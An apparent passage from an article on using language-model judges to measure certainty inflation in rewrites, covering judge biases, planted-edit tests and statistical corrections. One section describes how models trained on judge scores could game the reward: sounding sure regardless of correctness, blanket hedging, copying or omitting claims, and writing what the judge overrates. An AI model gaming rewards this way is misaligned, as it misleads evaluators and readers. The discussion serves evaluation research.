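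Length bias is harder to correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports earlier findings that judges favour longer answers more than people do, but the bias can reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studied five reward models, which score responses to train language models. An older one favoured long correct answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had trained them not to reward length. A correction designed for the older model would make the newer ones' bias worse.

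Dropping a hedge also shortens the sentence, so an evaluator who adjusts certainty scores for length may remove real inflation of certainty along with the judge's length bias. It is better to test the judge on pairs that differ in length but not in certainty.

Judges may also favour texts from their own model family. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used three judges, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and cited the poor scores of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as evidence that the judges did not favour related models. That argument is weak, since the two models might have scored even worse with unrelated judges. A better check compares how different judges score the same outputs. Suppose a GPT judge finds inflation in 20% of GPT's rewrites and 30% of Claude's, while a Claude judge finds it in 26% and 28%. The gap between the two models is then 10 points with the GPT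 judge and 2 points with the Claude judge. At least one judge may be favouring its own family, but identifying which requires a third judge or human labels.

GPT-5.4 mini judged its own rewrites and those of related models, so Belem and colleagues had reason to check its judgements. It found fewer distortions in its own X-ray paraphrases (11%) than in GPT-5.4 nano's (26%). The small classifier, which is not a GPT model, also found fewer in mini's (4% against 7%), which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. In news rewriting, though, mini led by 4.8 points in its own judgement but by only 1.5 according to the classifier, and a 1.5-point lead is too small to mean much with 397 findings.

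Even a newer model from the same family can behave differently as a judge. When Elkins and Chun replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and kept the prompt, the new judge sorted everything into two of the five categories, even fewer than the old judge had used. The wording of the prompt also matters. Xu and colleagues cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks in which a few rewordings were enough to make any result statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore settle on the judge and its prompt before they see the results, and recode the old outputs whenever either changes.

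### Planting errors to see whether the judge finds them

An evaluator can expose most of these errors by making edits whose effect is known in advance. Take the sentence "Regular naps may improve memory in older adults." The judge compares it with five edited versions:

| Edited version | What changed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regular naps improve memory in older adults. | The hedge is gone | Edited version more certain |
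| It is just conceivable that regular naps improve memory in older adults. | The hedge is stronger | Original more certain |
| Memory in older adults could benefit from regular naps. | Only the phrasing | No clear difference |
| Regular naps, for example after lunch, may improve memory in older adults. | Extra detail | No clear difference |
| Regular naps may improve memory. | Wider scope | No clear difference |

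Each pair appears in both orders, which makes ten questions. If the judge gets the first two versions right but rates the one about lunch as more certain in both orders, the problem is probably length or detail. If it picks whichever text comes second when only the phrasing has changed, the problem is order. A result from one sentence could be chance, so the evaluator needs about a hundred sentences. Some should already be firm, such as "Regular naps improve memory", with "definitely" as the planted edit, to reveal a judge that can't distinguish degrees of certainty near the top of its scale.

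Belem and colleagues ran a test like this on 100 pairs of each kind, without the length and scope edits. The table shows how often each judge gave the right direction, and how often it reported a change when it should have reported none.

| Judge | Found lowered certainty | Found raised certainty | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 80 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning first | 99 | 91 | 13 |

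Reasoning before answering helped the judge find real changes but also tripled its false alarms. The researchers read more than 60 of its inconsistent verdicts and found that it often described a difference as minimal and then reasoned its way to a preference anyway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning made judges more robust to every bias tested, including order and length. These findings are compatible because ignoring an irrelevant feature is a different task from recognising that two texts are equally certain.

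Changing the judge can also change the inflation rate measured for the same model. If a model really inflated 40% of its claims, and the judges performed as they did here, its measured rate would be about 29% with nano, 34% with mini and 42% with mini when it reasoned first.

Planted edits are usually more obvious than the changes models make on their own, so a judge will probably do better on this test than on ordinary rewrites.

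The paraphrases meant to preserve certainty also measure the judge's false-alarm rate. A distortion rate close to that rate is little evidence of real distortion. People should write or check these paraphrases, because a language model asked to keep the certainty constant may change it.

A second judge from a different model family can show whether the conclusions depend on the first. For paraphrases of scientific findings, the pairwise judge gave Llama 3.3 the highest distortion rate and GPT-5.4 nano the lowest, while the classifier gave Gemini the highest and Qwen3 8B the lowest. Both gave the same three models higher distortion rates than the same two, so that split is fairly secure, but the order within each group is not. Agreement between judges is only partial reassurance, since they may share a bias.

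### When the score becomes a training target

So far the models have not been trained on the judge's scores. Such training can teach a model to exploit these errors, because it reinforces whatever scores highly, including answers the judge overrates by mistake.

Existing reward models penalize hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models still preferred the direct answer to the hedged one. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to sound sure whether or not it is right.

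Their remedy works inside the reward model. They average its internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction p. For a new answer with activations h, they then remove the part that lies along that direction:

adjusted h = h − (p · h) p,

where p has length 1. After this change, the reward models tended to prefer direct answers to questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers to questions they had got wrong. That is closer to rewarding justified confidence, although sycophancy did not yield to the same treatment.

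A reward for particular words is much easier to exploit. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) built a reward that counts words such as "definitely", "sure" and "right", to imitate raters who like confident answers. This reward would count the hedged sentence "I'm not sure that's right" as confident twice, because it contains "sure" and "right".

A reward for hedging has the mirror-image flaw, because a model can hedge everything without paying attention to the evidence. The developers of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guarded against this by multiplying the reward by

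exp(−c × excess hedges),

where the excess is the number of vague phrases beyond a free allowance that grows with the length of the caption. If c were 0.1, five excess hedges would cut the reward by about 39%. This discourages blanket hedging, but the formula cannot tell a justified hedge from an empty one, and a model could learn to use up its allowance every time.

Tying the reward to correctness is sounder where the right answer is known. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only when

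p > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and about 99% when λ = 100. Declining every question scores zero, so a model that can answer some questions correctly scores higher by answering them.

For uncertainty preservation, the source text determines how certain each claim should be. A model that added "may" to every claim would lose points on the firm ones, provided the training texts include enough of them and the reward penalises deflation as well as inflation. If 90% of the claims were tentative, the same habit could score 90%. A model could also game the reward by copying the source word for word, or by leaving out every hedged claim, since the usual measures exclude claims that disappear. The reward would have to penalise copying and omission too.

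Training on hedges could also change a model's wording without changing its beliefs, and an evaluator could then no longer read its hedges as a sign of doubt. This matters less for paraphrases, because one that keeps the radiologist's "could" does what the evaluator wanted, whatever the model believes. The remaining danger is that the judge and readers interpret a hedge differently. For instance, a model might learn that ending with "more research is needed" satisfies the judge, even though readers skip over it and take the diagnosis as settled.

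Developers can check for this by also scoring outputs with human readers and a judge from another model family, neither of which is used in training. If training raises the original judge's preservation score from 60% to 90%, but the readers' score only from 60% to 65%, the model has mostly learned to write text that the judge overrates.

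## How can imperfect automatic coding still give a sound estimate?

An evaluator can estimate how often a model inflates certainty even with an automatic judge that mislabels many texts, as long as people also label a random sample of those texts. By comparing the two sets of labels on that sample, the evaluator can estimate the error in the judge's overall rate and correct for it. Without human labels, judging more texts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

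Highly accurate automatic labels can still give a misleading estimate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated an analysis whose automatic labels were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of texts can still put the overall rate 10 percentage points too high or too low if all its mistakes go the same way. Such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

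### Correcting for missed and false flags

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly inflated claims that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other claims that it correctly leaves unflagged. The claims it flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms, so

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

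Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of the claims written by each of two models, X and Y. Its sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 on X's claims and 0.80 on Y's, perhaps because Y writes longer sentences and the judge mistakes length for confidence. The true rates are then

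X: (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%

Y: (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%.

The raw rates are identical, but X inflates certainty 1.7 times as often as Y. An evaluator who measured the judge's error rates only on X and applied them to both models would have missed the difference.

Correcting a model's score with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can also give a worse estimate than not correcting at all. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was far worse at marking its answers. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

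| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error and gave an interval that firmly favoured the wrong model. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. Both problems come from the formula's denominator. When the denominator is 0.09, a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected rate.

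Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's quality across models before applying the same correction to them, but a shared correction can still mislead when that comparison finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the data were compatible with the judge marking both models equally well, and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, with an interval that excluded zero.

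Even with the right error rates, the corrected estimate may be less precise than a plain average of the human labels used to estimate those rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on each to improve on the human average when the true rate is 50%, and about 0.89 when it is 20%.

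The Rogan-Gladen correction does have the advantage that the human-labelled texts can contain a different share of inflated claims from the texts under evaluation. An evaluator can therefore add inflated claims to the labelled texts to measure sensitivity well. The added claims have to be realistic, because a judge might catch 95% of planted edits but only 80% of ordinary cases. Using 0.95 instead of 0.80 in the formula for X would give a rate of 24% instead of 29%.

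### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the judge's rate on a large set of texts and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small random set:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the small set).

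The judge's rate is the true rate plus the judge's average error. The small set gives an unbiased estimate of that error, so subtracting the estimate from the judge's rate corrects the error on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of 10,000 claims. People and the judge both label another 400 claims, drawn at random from the same collection:

| | Judge: inflated | Judge: not inflated |
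|---|---|---|
| Human: inflated | 86 | 18 |
| Human: not inflated | 30 | 266 |

The human rate is 104/400, or 26%, and the judge's rate on these claims is 116/400, or 29%. The estimate is therefore 0.30 + (0.26 − 0.29) = 0.27.

Its standard error has one part from each set. On the small set, the difference between the two labels is 1, −1 or 0, so its variance is the disagreement rate (48/400, or 0.12) minus the square of the average difference:

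standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 + (0.12 − 0.03²) / 400) = 0.018.

The human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400) = 0.022. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, combining the 400 human labels with the automatic codes gives about the same precision as 600 human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight on the judge:

estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set).

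A weight of 1 gives the simple version and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The weight that minimises the variance depends on how closely the two sets of labels correlate, and here it is about 0.65. The same data then give these results:

| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 30.0% | 0.5 points, ignoring bias | – |
| Human labels alone | 26.0% | 2.2 points | 400 |
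| Rogan-Gladen | 27.4% | 2.3 points | about 350 |
| Prediction-powered, simple | 27.0% | 1.8 points | about 600 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 26.7% | 1.6 points | about 760 |

The corrected methods rank in the same order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the simple prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard estimator based on the same data is more precise than the weighted version. When they estimated win rates from real chatbot comparisons with a tenth of the human labels, the 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide. The weighted version's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

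To compare models, an evaluator needs a labelled sample from each. For two models like the one in the example, with 400 human labels each, adding automatic coding reduces the margin of error for the difference between their rates from 6.1 points to about 4.4. Both margins assume that the claims are independent, so they would be wider if the sample included several responses to the same prompt.

Correction does not make every comparison accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true lead of 4.8. The labelled questions may not have been typical of the rest.

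### Why a mediocre judge saves little work

The simple version helps only if the judge's rate of disagreement with people is lower than the variance of the human labels across texts. In the example, the disagreement rate is 0.12 and the variance is 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.19. If the disagreement rate rose to 0.20, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

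A judge must match people more closely when faults are rare. When 5% of claims are inflated, the variance of the human labels is only 0.0475, so a judge that matches people on 95% of claims provides no gain.

The weighted version avoids this loss in large samples because it can give a poor judge a small weight. Its gain still has a ceiling. However many texts the judge labels, the number of human labels is in effect multiplied by at most

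1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between human and judge labels.

| Correlation | Most that 400 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

The correlation in the example is 0.70, so judging a million claims instead of 10,000 would add very little.

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. If a model preserves certainty in 95% of claims, for example, the limit applies to any judge that matches people on 95% or fewer of those claims. Better models are therefore harder to evaluate with few human labels, because the judge's mistakes become as common as the faults it is meant to detect. In experiments on a knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when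 leading models judged much weaker ones.

Other measured gains are also modest. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test on the safety benchmark R-Judge in which the judge's raw rate was off by about 13 points. The corrected intervals were valid and 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, which is like having 40% to 55% more labels. That gain is worthwhile when experts do the labelling, but some expert labels are still needed.

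### Choosing which texts people label

Random sampling from all the claims wastes some effort, since most claims are unproblematic. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, lets an evaluator sample some kinds of text more heavily. It requires only that every text has a known chance of selection above zero. Each text then gets an adjusted label:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.

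If nobody labelled the text, the adjusted label is the prediction. The prediction can be the judge's label or the output of a program that combines that label with other facts about the text.

Suppose people label a random 20% of the claims that the judge flagged and a random 2% of those it did not. When they find an inflated claim that the judge missed, its adjusted label is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.02 = 50. When they reject a flag, the adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.20 = −4. Neither number means anything for a single claim. The missed claim counts as 50 because it represents about 50 unflagged claims, 49 of which nobody checked. The average of the adjusted labels over all claims is an unbiased estimate of the inflation rate. If every claim has the same chance of selection and the prediction is the judge's label, this average is the simple prediction-powered estimate.

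Sampling a group too thinly is risky because each sampled claim then gets a large weight. With the weights here, each miss that people find among the unflagged claims in a set of 10,000 would raise the estimated rate by half a percentage point.

Adjusted labels can also replace ordinary labels in a regression, for example to test whether inflation increases with the length of the source. With ordinary labels, a judge whose errors depend on length could make this relationship appear even if it doesn't exist.

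Egami and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks with 100 expert labels each. On a misinformation task, where the model's labels were 78% accurate, the uncorrected rate was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. Adjusting the labels removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true rate 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was 57% accurate, the adjustment reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

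The correction works only if the texts people label are sampled with known probabilities, so people can't simply label whichever texts catch their attention. The labelled texts also can't be used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If they are not, the estimate moves towards the rate the human coders would have reported for the whole collection. Suppose the true inflation rate is 20%, and the coders miss 10% of inflated claims and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would report a rate of 26%, and the corrected estimate would also be 26% on average. More human labels would only narrow the interval around 26%.

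Double-checking can reduce slips of this kind, but it cannot help when a text supports more than one reasonable label, a situation that researchers call rating indeterminacy. A change from "suspicious for" to "possible" may be one such case. Nakamura and colleagues argue that for texts like these there is no single true label to recover, and propose "ambiguity-aware bounds". For a rate, the bounds are

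lower limit = share of texts that clearly have the feature

upper limit = lower limit + share of ambiguous texts.

If reviewers find that 84 of 400 claims are clearly inflated and another 40 are ambiguous, between 21% and 31% of the sample is inflated.

To extend the bounds to a large collection, Nakamura and colleagues have several models label every text and treat disagreement between them as a sign of ambiguity. People then review a random subset to correct that proxy, much as they would correct a judge. Suppose the models disagree on 14% of 10,000 claims. In the reviewed subset, the models disagree on 12% and the reviewers consider 10% ambiguous. The estimated share of ambiguous claims is 14% + (10% − 12%), or 12%, so the bounds are 12 points apart.

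Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They reviewed 200 random passages and judged 24 ambiguous. Different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of countries. Design-based supervised learning gave a much narrower interval for the same data, but only because it treated the majority human label as correct for every passage.

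The bounds are cautious because they allow for every ambiguous text being coded the same way. That is realistic if one unresolved rule causes all the ambiguity, but less so if the texts are ambiguous for unrelated reasons. The bounds can also make a difference between two models look less certain than it is. Suppose model X's rate lies between 20% and 32% and model Y's between 26% and 38%. The ranges overlap, but if the same kind of phrase is ambiguous for both models, applying either reading consistently leaves Y 6 points higher.

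Another way to handle indeterminacy is to estimate the average reading. If half of clinicians find a rewrite more certain than its source, the rewrite counts as 0.5. The label from one randomly chosen clinician is then a noisy but unbiased measure of the target, and prediction-powered inference works without further changes. Nakamura and colleagues object that averaging defines a new quantity, which depends on how much weight each interpretation gets. This objection is a good one for concepts the researcher has to define, such as a security threat. It has less force for expressed certainty, because the evaluator often wants to know what share of readers would take a suspicion for a diagnosis.

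Xu and colleagues instead try to estimate how much of a judge's error comes from the task itself. They have new annotators label the same texts and calculate

error due to the task = judge's error × human error / (human error + judge's error).

If the judge is one level off on 15% of texts and the annotators on 10%, the formula attributes 6 percentage points of the judge's error to the task and 9 to the judge. This split is somewhat arbitrary. If the annotators and the judge were wrong on exactly the same 10% of texts, the formula would attribute only half of the judge's errors to the task. Checking whether they err on the same texts would be more informative than comparing their error rates.

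### Choices that can change the conclusion

An evaluator chooses a judge, a prompt and a threshold for what counts as a change, and each choice can affect the result. A team that tries every combination of three judges, four prompts and two thresholds runs 24 analyses. If two models did not differ and the analyses were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one analysis showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Analyses of the same texts are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

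Joachim Baumann and colleagues call this problem "LLM hacking". In the replication mentioned earlier, which used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result significant. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt until the results look plausible will tend to stop at the results they expected.

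Correcting with human labels makes the estimate less sensitive to the choice of judge and prompt, because a worse judge or prompt then mostly widens the interval instead of shifting the estimate. But a team that calculates 24 corrected estimates and reports only the most striking one will still exaggerate.

The remedy is to make the choices before seeing the results and to report the alternatives. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for this, with 45 questions on five cards covering the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the checks on the results. Some questions cover matters that technical reports often leave out, such as who the evaluation is for, whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong result could do.

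For a study of certainty inflation, the most important entries would be:

| Decide before the main run | Report with the results |
|---|---|
| The codebook and the smallest change that counts | Any changes to the codebook after the trial phase |
| The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt | Every model and prompt tried, with its trial results |
| When prompt tuning will stop | The date of the run and the reason for choosing this judge |
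| How many texts people will label, and each text's chance of selection | Sensitivity and specificity for each evaluated model, with intervals |
| The correction method and the planned comparisons | Raw and corrected rates, with what the intervals include |

The entries on correction and error rates draw more on a checklist by Fiedler than on the cards. Chehbouni and colleagues ask whether the team has tested the judge's validity and reliability, but they don't ask for its error rates on each model. A team could truthfully answer that the judge's scores correlate well with human ones and still publish a raw rate that is 10 points too high. Fiedler asks for the error rates, says whether a correction may be shared between models, and advises weaker claims when the judge is poor. Neither proposal comes with evidence that teams who follow it produce better evaluations.

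Even a full record does not guarantee that others can repeat the work. Chehbouni and colleagues note that companies may update or withdraw a proprietary judge without notice, and they ask whether the team offers an open-source alternative. If the team also published the judge's label for every text next to the human labels, other researchers could recalculate the correction or try a different threshold after the judge is no longer available.
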